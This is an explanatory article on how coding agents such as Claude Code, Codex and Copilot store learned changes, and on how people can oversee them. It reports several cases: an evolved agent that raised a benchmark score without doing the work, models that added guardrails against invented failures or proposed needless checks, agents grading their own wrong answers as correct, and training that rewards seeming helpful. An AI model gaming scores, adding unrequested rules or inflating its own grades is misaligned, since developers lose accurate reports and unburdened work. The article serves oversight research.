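# Overseeing coding agents that change their own behaviour between sessions

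## What a coding agent is and which of its parts can change

A coding agent is software in which a large language model takes actions, as well as producing text, to complete a programming task. It opens files, runs commands, edits code and looks at the results, continuing until the task seems done. Developers use coding agents to fix bugs, add features and restructure old code. Examples include Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI.

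Many coding agents start each job with nothing saved from the last one. A growing number keep notes about how a project works, procedures that succeeded, or rules drawn from a developer's complaints. An agent that keeps such changes and uses them in later work is an adaptive coding agent, and each change it keeps is a learned change. Learned changes save developers from repeating themselves, but the agent a developer supervised last week may behave differently today even though nobody has installed a new version.

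### The loop and the software around the model

*How Claude Code works*, Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, divides the agent's loop into three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. After a request to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. The model chooses each step based on what the previous one returned, and the developer can interrupt at any point.

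A model on its own can only output text. A coding agent's other abilities come from its harness, which is the software, settings and instructions around the model that determine what it sees and what it can do. When the model outputs a request to run a command, the harness runs the command and adds the result to the context window, which is all the text the model can take into account at one time. The context window also includes the conversation so far, the contents of files and any standing instructions.

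A session is one continuous run of an agent. Each new session starts with a fresh context window, so a correction made on Monday has no effect on Tuesday unless the harness loads it again. A developer can also reopen Monday's session, which restores its history. Even within a session, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary when the context window fills up, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early on may be lost. Anything that must last therefore has to be stored outside the conversation.

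A context file is a text file of instructions, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, that the harness loads at the start of a session. People write most of these files, and teams share them through version control, the system that records every change to a project's files. Memory consists of notes that the agent or its harness stores and retrieves later. Claude Code writes its own notes from the developer's corrections and preferences, and loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, whichever comes first, into every session. A skill is a stored procedure, such as the steps for releasing a new version. The context window holds a short description of each skill from the start, and the full text is added only when a task calls for it.

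Context files, memory and skills reach the model as text, which the model might not follow. Anthropic describes the first two as "context, not enforced configuration". A hook, by contrast, is code that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop. A hook that runs just before a command executes can block the command, regardless of what the model has chosen.

The harness also keeps a trace, a record of the agent's steps in a session. Claude Code saves each message, tool use and result to a plain-text log on the developer's machine. A trace does not by itself change the agent's behaviour, but an agent can draw lessons from it, and a person can use it to see what the agent did.

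### Changing the program and changing the agent

Suppose a developer sees a coding agent run `npm install` in a JavaScript project and types "use pnpm, not npm". npm and pnpm are rival package managers, programs that download the outside libraries a project depends on. Each keeps its own lock file listing the libraries' exact versions, so a project that mixes the two has two lists that may disagree. The agent deletes npm's lock file, reinstalls everything with pnpm, and adds "This project uses pnpm" to its memory. When the developer opens a new session the next day and asks for a charting library, the agent installs it with pnpm without being reminded.

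Monday's session changed the lock file, which is part of the program being built, and the line in memory, which is part of the agent building it. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, are the same on both days. Only the text in its context window differs.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, make this distinction the basis of a survey of 108 methods. They write the agent at round t of its adaptation as

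A_t = (S_t, H_t, θ_t)

S_t stands for the agent's assets: memory, skills, tools and context. H_t is its architecture, meaning the code that controls the loop, the order of the stages of work and, where several agents cooperate, the division of labour between them. θ_t is the model's weights. (The survey reserves the word "harness" for the control code, one part of H_t. Developers mostly use it more broadly, for nearly everything except θ_t.)

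When the agent works on a task q in an environment E, three things come out:

(z_t, τ_t, f_t) = Execute(A_t, q, E)

Here z_t is the software it produced or revised, τ_t is the trace, and f_t is the feedback. An update mechanism U then turns the trace and the feedback into a candidate for the next version of the agent:

Ã_{t+1} = U(A_t, τ_t, f_t)

The tilde marks a proposal. If a person or an automatic check accepts the candidate, it becomes A_{t+1}. If the candidate is rejected, A_{t+1} is the same as A_t. Revision produces a new candidate. The index t counts rounds of adaptation, so one long task may contain several. In the pnpm case, z_t is the repaired project, τ_t is the log of commands, and f_t is the developer's one sentence. The candidate differs from the old agent by a single line in S_t.

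Changes to the agent and changes to the program differ in function, but a file's location may not show which kind an edit is. An AGENTS.md file, which gives the agent instructions, sits in the project's repository beside the source code. A single commit, or saved set of edits, can therefore alter both the program and the agent, and a reviewer sees both as a few lines of changed text.

Zhou and colleagues also define a measure of how far an update changes behaviour. At a decision point x, δ_t(x) is the total variation distance between the probabilities that the old and new agents assign to the possible next actions. With only two options, that distance is the change in the probability of either one. Suppose that when installing a library, the agent chooses npm 90% of the time without the note and 5% of the time with it. Then δ_t(x) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 at that decision, and it is presumably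 close to zero when the agent names a variable. It could also be zero when the agent installs a library, if the agent would have noticed the pnpm lock file and used pnpm without the note.

A value above zero means that behaviour changed, but not necessarily for the better. The survey measures improvement separately with ΔJ_t, the average difference in score between the new agent and the old one on the tasks where the change is supposed to apply, with the same budget for both.

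That gap between change and improvement runs through the survey's definition of a self-evolving coding agent, which has four criteria:

1. The update must alter an identifiable part of A_t. A system such as AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, improves the programs it is working on, and that search alone does not qualify.
2. The system must generate the update from coding experience and feedback.
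3. Later work must actually use the update. Storage alone is insufficient.
4. Its use must make the agent more capable, reliable or efficient, as shown by comparison with the agent before the update under comparable conditions.

The pnpm note meets the first two requirements on Monday and the third on Tuesday. We can't know whether it meets the fourth until somebody runs the comparison, and almost nobody will do that for a one-line note. The survey relaxes this requirement for commercial products, which need only a documented way of retaining state to be included. "Adaptive coding agent" is the wider term because it doesn't require improvement. It is the useful term for oversight, since a change that makes an agent worse needs at least as much attention as one that helps.

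### Why deeper changes are harder to trace and reverse

Zhou and colleagues order assets, architecture and weights by depth. The pnpm lesson could enter the agent at any of the three.

A line in memory about installing software influences the sessions that load it, mostly when the agent installs something. Anyone who finds the file can read the line and delete it.

If the lesson is stored as a hook that rejects every command beginning with "npm", it applies to every task that passes through the harness. It also blocks commands nobody meant to forbid, such as an install in an old subfolder that still depends on npm. According to the survey, a conditional rule like this can fail by hardly ever triggering or by triggering when the original behaviour was right. But a hook is code, so version control can restore the previous version.

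Suppose that a provider trains the model on sessions like Monday's. The preference is then stored in the model's weights, where no one can look it up. It may affect the agent's work on other projects, and the model may also have learned some incidental feature of those sessions. Undoing the change requires restoring an earlier copy of the weights, which also discards every other change in the newer copy.

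Behaviour is also harder to trace to a change in weights than to a memory note. A note has to enter the context window before it can affect anything, so a complete enough record of the session will show it. Weights affect every choice without being retrieved, so a developer puzzled by an odd choice of package manager might suspect the training but would have no stored item to inspect.

Depth is only a rough guide to how much damage a bad update can do, because the damage also depends on the update's scope. Anthropic lets an organisation install one context file that applies to all users of a machine, in every repository. A careless line in that file is shallow in the survey's sense but applies much more widely than a hook in a single project. It may also affect decisions its author never considered, since the line stays in the model's context throughout the session.

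For now, changes at the deepest level, the model's weights, are mostly limited to research. Of the 14 products that Zhou and colleagues list as of September 2026, 11 change only assets and three change the architecture. None is publicly documented to update its model's weights from a customer's repository. Most of what a developer has to oversee today is therefore text and code that a person could, in principle, read.

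### Four moments at which a person could step in

Feedback and change need not coincide. The survey separates four events:

t_observe ≤ t_propose ≤ t_adopt ≤ t_reuse

The agent observes something, proposes a change, adopts it so that it will affect later execution, and eventually reuses it. In the pnpm case, the agent reads the developer's remark, drafts a note, saves it where the harness will load it, and uses it during Tuesday's installation.

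A person can act at each stage. At the observation stage, the developer controls part of the evidence. For example, the instruction "Use pnpm, not npm" doesn't specify whether the rule covers this project, all of the developer's projects or just this afternoon. Adding "in this repository" would save the agent from having to guess. Research systems rarely use human input of this kind. By the survey's count, 5 of the 108 methods used human judgements to construct or select updates, while 99 used the results of running code.

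Between proposal and adoption, a person can read the draft, narrow it, ask what it is based on, or refuse it. Gemini CLI holds the notes and skills it extracts until the user approves them. Claude Code saves its notes directly and lets the user edit them afterwards, so proposal and adoption happen at almost the same time. The signs in the formula allow for this, but it leaves the user no time to check a note before adoption.

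When a session reuses stored items, a developer can check which ones it has loaded, stop an action in progress, and change or remove the item that led to it. A given note is adopted once but may be reused hundreds of times, in circumstances nobody considered when the agent saved it.

How long the agent waits before adopting a change also matters. A change adopted mid-task can use fresh detail, but it is based on one unfinished attempt. If the agent waits until the task ends, it also has the complete trace and the final test results. Waiting across many tasks can show whether a pattern recurs, but it delays any benefit. Zhou and colleagues consider early adoption appropriate when a change is narrow and easy to reverse. Early adoption also gives a human reviewer less time to examine the change.

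### What oversight means

Overseeing an adaptive coding agent means knowing what has changed in it, judging whether it should have changed, and being able to correct it.

*Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on coding agents has concentrated on autonomy and neglected the people who work with them. It defines verification as a user's ability to assess whether an agent's output is correct, and measures it by how often the human judgement agrees with the true answer. Steerability is the agent's ability to expose decision points and respond to human control during a task. Both terms apply to the current task. Oversight of learned changes also requires verification and steerability, but the overseer has to judge the agent itself, and their control has to last beyond the session.

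They also define adaptability as the agent's ability to update itself from experience so that it performs better later without losing what it could already do. They measure it as average performance after k rounds of experience minus performance at the start. An agent could score well on that measure without its developer knowing what it had stored. Wang and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with a developer who tells an agent to use logging instead of print statements. They ask whether the lesson will last until next week, and whether the agent could resolve a contradictory preference and ask for confirmation. They add that researchers have yet to evaluate systematically whether proposed remedies improve collaboration over several sessions.

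The parts of oversight can fail separately. A developer who does not know that the pnpm note exists will blame the model when the agent runs pnpm in the old npm subfolder. If she finds the note but no record of its origin, she cannot tell whether it reflects a team decision or a passing remark. Even if she knows where the note came from and deletes it, she may see the same behaviour the next morning because the agent had already copied the rule into a skill.

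## How agents learn from corrections, past sessions and their own exploration

After a developer complained, the agent saved her words, "This project uses pnpm", to its memory. She could instead have typed them into a context file herself, or the agent could have learned the same lesson from a colleague who objected to a stray npm lock file in code review. How the agent learns a lesson matters for oversight because it determines who can object before the lesson takes effect and who can find it afterwards.

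### Rules that people write

The simplest learned change is a line that a person adds to a context file. In its documentation as of November 2026, Anthropic recommends adding one when Claude repeats a mistake or when a developer retypes a correction from last session. The author approves the line by writing it. If the file is in the shared repository, colleagues can read the line and object before it reaches them. The line normally takes effect at the start of the next session.

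People can also approve text that the agent drafted. Claude Code's `/init` command analyses a codebase and creates a first CLAUDE.md from the build commands and conventions it finds. With an optional setting, it presents a proposal before writing anything. The command also copies in relevant parts of the rules a team wrote for other tools, such as Cursor or Copilot, so a new file may contain older lines that the agent didn't write.

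Where Claude Code saves an instruction depends on small differences in wording. If a developer tells it to remember to "always use pnpm, not npm", it saves that to its own notes on her machine. To share the rule with her team, she has to ask for it to be added to CLAUDE.md. She may not realise this and think that the rule already applies to the whole team.

A rule in a shared file may also fail to reach the model. According to the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md files directly. By November it read them, but by default only if there was no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. CLAUDE.local.md is a private file that developers keep out of version control. If a developer adds one to a project that relies on AGENTS.md, her agent stops reading the team's rules, and no shared file shows the change.

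### Notes that the agent writes for itself

Claude Code's auto memory is on by default in local sessions. It holds four kinds of note:

- the user's role, expertise and working preferences
- corrections the user made and approaches she confirmed
- ongoing work, deadlines and decisions that the code and its history don't reveal
- places to find outside information, such as an issue tracker

Claude doesn't save anything it can work out from the code. In June, the list of things it saved still included debugging insights and architecture notes. The narrower list leaves out many notes that a code change could make false, but it also means that most of the remaining notes can't be checked against the code.

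When Claude saves a note, a message such as "Saved 2 memories" appears, and the developer can open the files with the `/memory` command. The notes stay on one machine, so two developers working on the same repository can have agents with different habits. Claude Code deletes session transcripts after a set period but keeps the notes until the user or Claude removes them, so a note can remain after the conversation that would explain it has been deleted.

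As of May 2026, the memory feature in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was off by default and unavailable in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, according to OpenAI's *Memories*. Windows Report's *Codex App Users in Europe Get Computer Use, Memories, Chrome Extension* describes how OpenAI later extended the feature to those regions, again off by default.

Once a user turns on memory, Codex waits until a thread (its name for a conversation) has been idle for a while. A model then extracts useful context from the thread in the background, and a later step consolidates memories across threads. Codex can skip this work when the user is close to her usage limit, so whether it saves a correction may depend on her remaining quota.

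For each thread, the user can choose whether Codex may use existing memories and whether it may create new ones from the conversation. Another setting excludes threads that used web search or other outside tools from memory creation, which keeps strangers' text out of memory. OpenAI advises against relying mainly on hand edits to the memory files for control, and tells teams to keep any rule that must always apply in AGENTS.md or checked-in documentation.

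OpenAI's *Chronicle*, an optional extension, uses background agents to generate memories from images of the user's screen. The user can pause the capture, but while it runs, a memory may come from something she never mentioned to the agent.

### Copilot's shared memory

What one person's agent learns through GitHub Copilot's memory can affect everyone else who uses the feature in the same repository. GitHub opened the feature to all paid plans as a public preview in January (GitHub, 2026). Users had to opt in until March, when GitHub turned it on by default for the individual Pro and Pro+ plans (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

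Copilot Memory is off by default for companies. As of June 2026, an administrator has to enable it, after which it is on for each user who doesn't opt out, according to GitHub's *Managing Copilot Memory for an organization or enterprise*. That month GitHub also extended memory on company plans from facts about repositories to users' personal preferences. According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory supports user preferences for Business, Enterprise* (2026), preference memory came on automatically wherever an administrator had already enabled the existing memory policy. Administrators who had agreed to store facts about code were therefore also storing users' preferences, without having made a second decision.

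In GitHub's example of how a repository fact arises, Copilot reviews a proposed change and detects that a developer has updated the same version number in the client library, the server and the documentation. It calls a memory tool to store a record with four fields. The subject is version synchronisation, and the fact is that the three numbers must match. The citations are the three file names and line numbers, and the reason is that a mismatch can break the integration.

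When a later session starts, Copilot adds the repository's most recent memories to the prompt, with an instruction to check the cited lines before using them. If the lines contradict a memory or no longer exist, Copilot encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the lines support the memory, the agent can store it again with a fresh date. In January, Copilot's memories expired after 28 days. By June, according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot deleted only memories that had gone unused for 28 days, so a fact that agents keep confirming can last indefinitely.

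Only activity by someone with write access can create a repository fact, but no one has to approve the fact. Repository owners can review the list of facts and delete entries. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* explains that asking the agent to forget a fact only votes it down and does not permanently delete it.

GitHub tested the citation check by planting false memories that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that agents caught the contradictions in all its test cases, but doesn't say how many cases there were. Such citations are also relatively easy to catch, and a false generalisation that cites real, relevant code would be harder.

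The version-number example has that problem because the cited lines can show that the three numbers match today, but not that they must match. If a later change leaves them different, the agent has to judge whether the team has dropped the convention or someone has made the mistake the memory was meant to prevent. GitHub announced in March that Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context, but a prompt to check a few lines cannot guarantee that.

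The results with real users are more informative. In randomised comparisons, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's pull requests (proposed sets of changes) when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. Positive feedback on Copilot's review comments was 77% with memory and 75% without. GitHub gives p-values below 0.00001 for both differences but no sample sizes. The merge figure is evidence that memory made the work more acceptable to developers, but it doesn't measure whether the code caused fewer problems afterwards or how often a memory made things worse.

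### Rules distilled from code review

A comment that a developer has accepted in code review is better evidence for a rule than a passing remark, because two people have considered it. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, describe a way to turn such comments into lasting instructions, which they used at Microsoft on a platform of more than 35 services. Their loop, published in July, has five steps:

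1. The agent writes or changes code.
2. It goes through a checklist of known mistakes before showing the result.
3. A human reviewer comments.
4. If an accepted comment identifies a kind of mistake that could recur, someone adds a rule to the shared instruction file.
5. Every later session loads the updated file.

The engineer who received the comment decides whether it should become a rule by asking whether the mistake could plausibly recur in a different context. Changes to the shared file are supposed to go through a pull request, which gives the team another chance to object.

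Each rule is recorded with its origin. Rule R17, for example, tells the agent to add any new internal web client to a security allowlist. Its record gives the scope (new registrations of internal clients), the reason (failures when the program runs), the matching checklist item, the date, and the review comment that prompted it. A developer who finds R17 inconvenient a year later could look up that comment before deciding whether to keep the rule, which she couldn't do with the pnpm note.

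Over four weeks the file grew from five behavioural rules to 18. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of mistake and found no recurrences in 74 "session-exposures" after the relevant rules were added. Those exposures come from only 11 sessions, and the counts match the number of sessions left after each rule appeared, with ten for a rule from the first session, nine for a rule from the second, and so on. The result is weaker evidence than the number suggests, because an exposure was any session that could load the rule, whether or not the work gave the agent an opportunity to make the mistake. Only four of the sessions were for generating code.

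Even if all 74 had been independent opportunities, a true error rate of 4% would produce no errors about one time in 20. The study had no control group, as Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge, so we don't know how often the agent would have repeated these mistakes without the rules. They also report that reviewers' attention shifted towards design, with mechanical errors and style making up only 14% of comments on 36 pull requests, but they give no earlier distribution to compare this with.

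In the breakdown of the 18 behavioural rules, seven came from human reviewers, four from automated review bots, four from the agent's own analysis and three from production errors. The abstract, however, attributes all of them to real review feedback. The instruction file also had only two committed revisions, and much of its growth happened locally, so it is doubtful that each rule had its own pull request.

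Aggarwal and Ghalaty claim that the set of errors the agent can detect "grows monotonically", meaning that it never shrinks. That may be true of the number of rules if nobody deletes any. But the agent could still get worse at catching errors, because a model can fail to follow its rules, and Anthropic warns that longer instruction files reduce adherence. A new rule can also be wrong and still pass Aggarwal and Ghalaty's automatic validation, which mostly checks that files have the right structure and sections.

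One of their own examples shows the danger. The agent had written a faulty condition of the form `!A || !B || !C` (not A, or not B, or not C), which they describe as always true. The resulting rule requires `!A && !B && !C` (not A, and not B, and not C). But the original expression is false whenever A, B and C all hold, so it is always true only if they can never all hold together. For example, a sign-up form should reject a user who leaves out her name, email address *or* password. The `||` version is correct there, and the `&&` version would reject her only if she left out all three. An agent that followed the rule would add a bug, and the recurrence count would still be zero.

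### Tools and new versions that the agent builds

An agent can also learn without anyone correcting it. Zhou and colleagues cite Live-SWE-agent, a research system that writes its own tools while it resolves an issue. If it keeps searching a large project for every place that calls a certain function, for example, it can write a small script to do the search and use that script for the rest of the task. The change takes effect at once, and no person approves it beforehand. The script may disappear when the task ends, but if the harness keeps it, later sessions start with a tool that the agent designed around one problem.

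SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent) and the Darwin Gödel Machine, two research systems from 2025, change the agent's own source code. The agent proposes an edit to its program, and the system tests the edited version on a set of coding tasks. SICA uses its best version so far to produce the next one. The Darwin Gödel Machine also keeps weaker versions in an archive, since later edits to one of them may produce a better agent.

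In this kind of search, a benchmark score does the work of a reviewer. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the score of an edit e, in their account of a related system named Harness-R1:

Δ̂(e) = (1/|V|) Σ [s(Aᵉ, q; B) − s(A, q; B)]

Like ΔJ_t, Δ̂(e) is an average difference in the score s under an equal budget B. It compares the agent with the edit, Aᵉ, to the agent without it, A, on each task q in a batch V. If an edit fixes two tasks out of ten and breaks one that used to work, Δ̂(e) is +0.1. Harness-R1 includes tasks that the agent could already solve so that Δ̂(e) reflects such breakages. But a rule that accepts every positive average would still accept this edit, despite the broken task. Δ̂(e) also doesn't measure behaviour outside the batch, and an agent can raise a score without doing the work it is meant to measure, as one version produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

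### Training on what users accept

Training can put a lesson into the model's weights. One common method uses pairs of outputs for the same request x: a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. For each pair, training tries to reduce

loss = −log sigmoid(β[log(π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))])

Here π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to an output, and π_ref is the probability that a frozen reference model gives to the same output. The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly differences between the two models affect the loss. Suppose x is a request for a charting library, y⁺ installs it with pnpm and y⁻ uses npm. If the two models are identical, the loss is 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the pnpm answer and halving that of the npm answer reduces the loss to 0.22.

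The formula works the same way however the pair was ranked. Agent-RLVR, a system in Zhou and colleagues' survey, ranks its attempts using executable feedback. A provider could use feedback from users instead, treating an edit that a developer kept as better than one she undid. But users rarely see two answers to the same request, so the provider would have to show them both or use a method that learns from reactions to single answers.

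Reactions are also ambiguous. A developer may undo an edit because it is wrong, because she has changed her mind, or because it touched a file she was working on. She may keep a bad edit because she didn't read it. Training on her approval can therefore reward an agent for seeming helpful even when it isn't. The provider decides whether to adopt the weights this training produces, and if it does, she gets them in a new version of the model.

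The routes differ most in who can object before a lesson takes effect:

| Route | Trigger | What the system keeps | Approval before use | Who can see it | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A person notices a repeated mistake | Line in a context file | Author; the team if shared | Anyone with access to the file | Usually next session |
| Claude Code auto memory | Correction or other useful fact | Local note | Nobody | User of that machine | From the time of writing |
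| Codex Memories | A thread goes idle | Local summaries and entries | Nobody, once on | User of that machine | Later threads |
| Copilot repository fact | Agent finds something useful | Fact with code citations | Nobody, once on | Repository administrators | Later sessions, for all memory users |
| Review rule | Accepted comment | Rule with its origin | Engineer, then the team | The team | Next session |
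| Tool built during a task | Agent needs it | Script | Nobody | Anyone reading the trace | Immediately |
| New version of the agent's code | Round of search | Source code | Benchmark score | Researchers | After selection |
| Training on reactions | Batch of user choices | Model weights | Provider | Nobody can read the lesson directly | New model version |

An agent may learn in several ways, and its records may not cover them all. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (Kang, 2026) audits a single deployment in which stored knowledge could change in four ways, only one of which was recorded in the ledger meant to compare each change with its outcome.

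### Preferences that no test expresses

In most research, coding agents learn from execution outcomes, which can't capture many of a developer's wishes. Zhou and colleagues found that 99 of 108 methods used execution outcomes and five used human judgements. This imbalance makes sense for research because tests are easy to repeat thousands of times, while a person gets tired and may give a different answer the next day.

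But suppose npm and pnpm both install the charting library and every test passes. The feedback (f_t in the survey's notation) is then the same in both cases, so an agent that learns only from test results has no reason to prefer pnpm. If npm finishes sooner, an agent rewarded for speed could learn to prefer npm, the opposite of what the developer wants.

She could turn the preference into a script that fails whenever npm's lock file appears. The agent could learn from the error, and the check would still work if the agent forgot the lesson. "Ask me before adding a dependency" could also become a check that runs at installation, but "don't make the code cleverer than it needs to be" is harder to convert because it calls for judgement every time.

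Old code provides some indirect evidence about taste. SWE-RL, another system in the survey, rewards a model for producing patches similar to those in a project's history. This can teach the model habits that no test covers, but it rewards copying someone's incidental choices as much as following a deliberate convention.

Product memories rely more on what users say and do, so they can store a preference for pnpm after one complaint. They have less to check that preference against later. Copilot compares a repository fact with lines of code, but for a personal preference it may have only a quotation from the user. GitHub says that Copilot then "uses its best judgment" about whether the preference still applies. GitHub's comparisons with real users tested repository memory, so they don't show how well Copilot makes that judgement.

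## When a lesson from one session misleads later ones

To learn from a session, an agent has to turn something that happened once into an instruction for tasks it hasn't seen. In one recorded session, Claude Code was fixing a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. It tried to run the tests with pytest, the usual Python test tool, found it missing, and then discovered that the project has its own test runner, `bin/test`. A good lesson from this is "Run SymPy's tests with `bin/test`."

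The same lines of the trace could also have produced bad lessons. "SymPy's tests don't work" would be false. "Never use pytest" would be too broad, since many other projects rely on it. "Use `bin/test` for the matrix tests" would be too narrow to help a session working on another part of the library. "Check code style before every commit" may be sensible, but it has nothing to do with what happened.

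Fixing a bug doesn't show whether the agent has drawn a useful lesson from it. Zhou and colleagues point out in their survey that a successful patch may leave behind an overgeneralised memory, while a failed attempt may contain a useful diagnosis. Finding out requires trying the lesson on a later task.

### Twelve changes tried on later tasks

The SymPy session is one of 30 in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?* by Treude and Baltes (2026). Treude and Baltes gave Claude Code, running the model Opus 5.5, issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects. After each session they ran `/retro`, a skill that prompts the agent to review its work and propose changes to its harness for a person to approve. They picked the first ten issues at random from five projects. They chose the other 20 from projects where they expected environment problems, such as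 tests that fail before the agent has changed any code, so the counts don't represent coding in general.

The reviews produced 125 proposals. Two language models classified them, and Treude settled the disagreements. Of these proposals, 101 responded to an event in the session, five were weakly connected to one, and 19 had no connection. Only nine of the 38 proposed executable checks could have reported a failure in the environment where the agent was working. Nearly all the others needed missing tools or would have run only if the agent made a commit, which it never did.

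Claude Code then implemented 24 proposals. Treude and Baltes could test only 11 of the results, because the others changed nothing relevant or addressed a problem they couldn't reproduce on another issue. They added a twelfth change, a set of pre-commit checks they wrote themselves from a proposal unconnected to any event. They ran one comparison for each change and a second for one of them, making 13 in total. Each comparison used a different issue from the same project, with five fresh sessions that had the change and five that didn't.

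They measured recurrence, meaning that a session did the thing the change was supposed to prevent. In five comparisons, the problem hardly ever came up even without the change. In another, no session read or ran the pre-commit checks. That left seven informative comparisons:

| Project | Change | Covered the problems that came up? | Recurrence without it | Recurrence with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
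| SymPy | Line naming `bin/test` | Yes | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy | List of three failing tests | Yes | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Astropy | Cache repair and comparison script | No | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sphinx | Failure list with AGENTS.md | No | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sphinx | Failure list with CLAUDE.md | No | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| SymPy | Failure list for two packages, with script | No | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 |
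| pytest | List of three failing tests | No | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The `bin/test` line worked as intended. The agent tried pytest first in all five sessions without the line and in none of the sessions with it. If the line had no effect, a split this complete would occur about once in 250 times. But the median session took longer, 156 seconds instead of 88. The new context file also had a line instructing the agent to run the project's lint checks (automatic checks for style and common errors) before finishing, and the agent did so in every session. The extra checks probably explain the delay, though Treude and Baltes didn't test the two lines separately. In every comparison, the number of sessions in which the agent solved its task changed by at most one.

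When a test fails after an edit, the agent can check whether the edit caused the failure by running the same test on the original code. A failure list, which records the tests that already fail, should make this check unnecessary. In Astropy, an astronomy library, the list included the failures that later sessions ran into, and none of those sessions ran the check. But only three of the five sessions without the list had run it, and chance alone would produce a difference like this about one time in 12.

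In Sphinx, a documentation tool, the lists of failing tests were too short. Each had two tests, and later sessions ran into other failures. One of the files also included an instruction for Claude Code to treat any failure missing from the list as a result of its own edits. On an unrelated Sphinx issue, four of the five sessions with this file compared results with the original code, while none of the five without it did. Median time was 245 seconds with the file and 82 seconds without it.

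The file listed only the failures that one session had happened to see, but its instruction made sense only if the list was complete. The agent's extra checks were a reasonable response to the contradiction. If it had followed the file without checking, it might have started repairing code that it hadn't broken.

Treude and Baltes are cautious about the pattern in their table. They chose later issues where the problem could arise, so a change might help less often in ordinary work. They also grouped the changes by coverage after seeing the outcomes. Coverage doesn't explain the second Astropy result, where recurrence fell even though the problem the cache repair addressed never came up. They studied only one agent, one version of `/retro` and problems with the environment.

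### Lessons about failures that never happened

Lint checks were the subject of 43 of the 125 proposals and came up in 29 of the 30 sessions. Eighteen of those proposals weren't prompted by anything that happened in the session. They arose because the skill's instructions count it as "a finding" when a project has neither a pre-commit hook nor an automated job to run its checks. An agent following these instructions will recommend lint checks whether or not bad style has ever caused it trouble. The advice may be good, but a developer who reads it in a session review could easily think that something went wrong in that session.

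Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Phantom Guardrails*, using a setting where they could be certain that nothing had gone wrong. They showed language models the records of a simple board game and asked them to improve the harness of the agent playing it. Every move was legal and labelled as legal. One of the four available additions to the harness was a guard against a "special-rule violation", although no such rule existed.

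When the records had no noticeable pattern, the models never chose this guard in 60 runs. When a few games happened to include a repeated square, they chose it in 15 of 60 runs and said the repeated moves probably broke a special rule. Repetition matters in some real board games, including chess. The models never chose the guard in 180 runs with three other patterns, which don't resemble any familiar rule.

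The wording of the task also mattered, because the instructions described the records as "failing games". When Wang and colleagues removed that description, or added a sentence saying the list of rules was complete, the invented failures disappeared. GLM-5.1 produced 11 of the 15, and two of the five models produced none in this test.

Those 15 were single proposals, and nothing made them permanent. A second experiment used a loop that accepted any addition that didn't lower the score and never removed one. The useless guard had entered one of 60 harnesses after the first round and 11 after the fourth, even though the instructions no longer assumed failures. It blocked nothing, so it couldn't lower the score, which was the only ground for rejection. When the loop instead required a recorded failure that the addition would have prevented, the guard entered none of the harnesses and the useful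 fixes entered all 60.

A board game with four possible additions is much simpler than a software project, and the guard did no damage in the game. The lint proposals suggest that something similar happens in real repositories, where an unnecessary rule takes up time in every later session.

### When the agent marks its own work

Asking for evidence of a failure helps only if there is a way to distinguish failure from success. After many tasks, nobody supplies the right answer, so the agent grades its own attempt and stores both the attempt and the grade.

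Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how generous these grades are. They define the error in the grade of a stored answer i as

b_i = r_i − U_i

where r_i is the grade the model gave (1 for correct, 0 for wrong) and U_i is the grade it deserved. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 31% of its own wrong answers, GPT-5.4 passed 41%, and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini passed 54%.

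The consequences build up when the agent consults its old answers. Asadolahi and colleagues studied an agent that writes database queries and looks at four similar earlier attempts, with their grades, before each new one. Suppose that a share p of the memories it trusts are wrong. Their model of the loop has two parts:

e(p) = e₀ + κp

q(p) = e·ℓ / (e·ℓ + (1 − e)·s)

The first equation gives the chance that the next query is wrong, which rises from e₀ at rate κ as the wrong share of memory grows. The second gives the share of newly trusted memories that are wrong, when the agent passes wrong queries with probability ℓ and right ones with probability s. The measured values were e₀ = 0.32, κ = 0.38, ℓ = 0.76 and s = 0.90. An agent that starts with a clean memory gets 32% of queries wrong, and 28% of the queries it passes are wrong. Once those are in memory, its error rate rises to 43%, and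 the wrong share of what it passes next rises to 39%. That share levels off at about 45%, close to the observed 42%.

Even so, the agent did better with its self-graded memory, answering 54.0% of 1,534 questions correctly, compared with 52.4% with no memory. Accuracy rose to 56.9% when the system lowered the grades of memories that showed signs of trouble, such as a query that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that wasn't in the question. The memory results are averages of only two runs, but accuracy was higher with the corrected grades in both.

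Review by a second model helped only a little. In the factual test, the correlation between stored grades and the truth rose from 0.22 to 0.32 when GPT-5.4 regraded the answers, and to 0.81 when the grader could look up outside evidence. The models tended to make many of the same mistakes.

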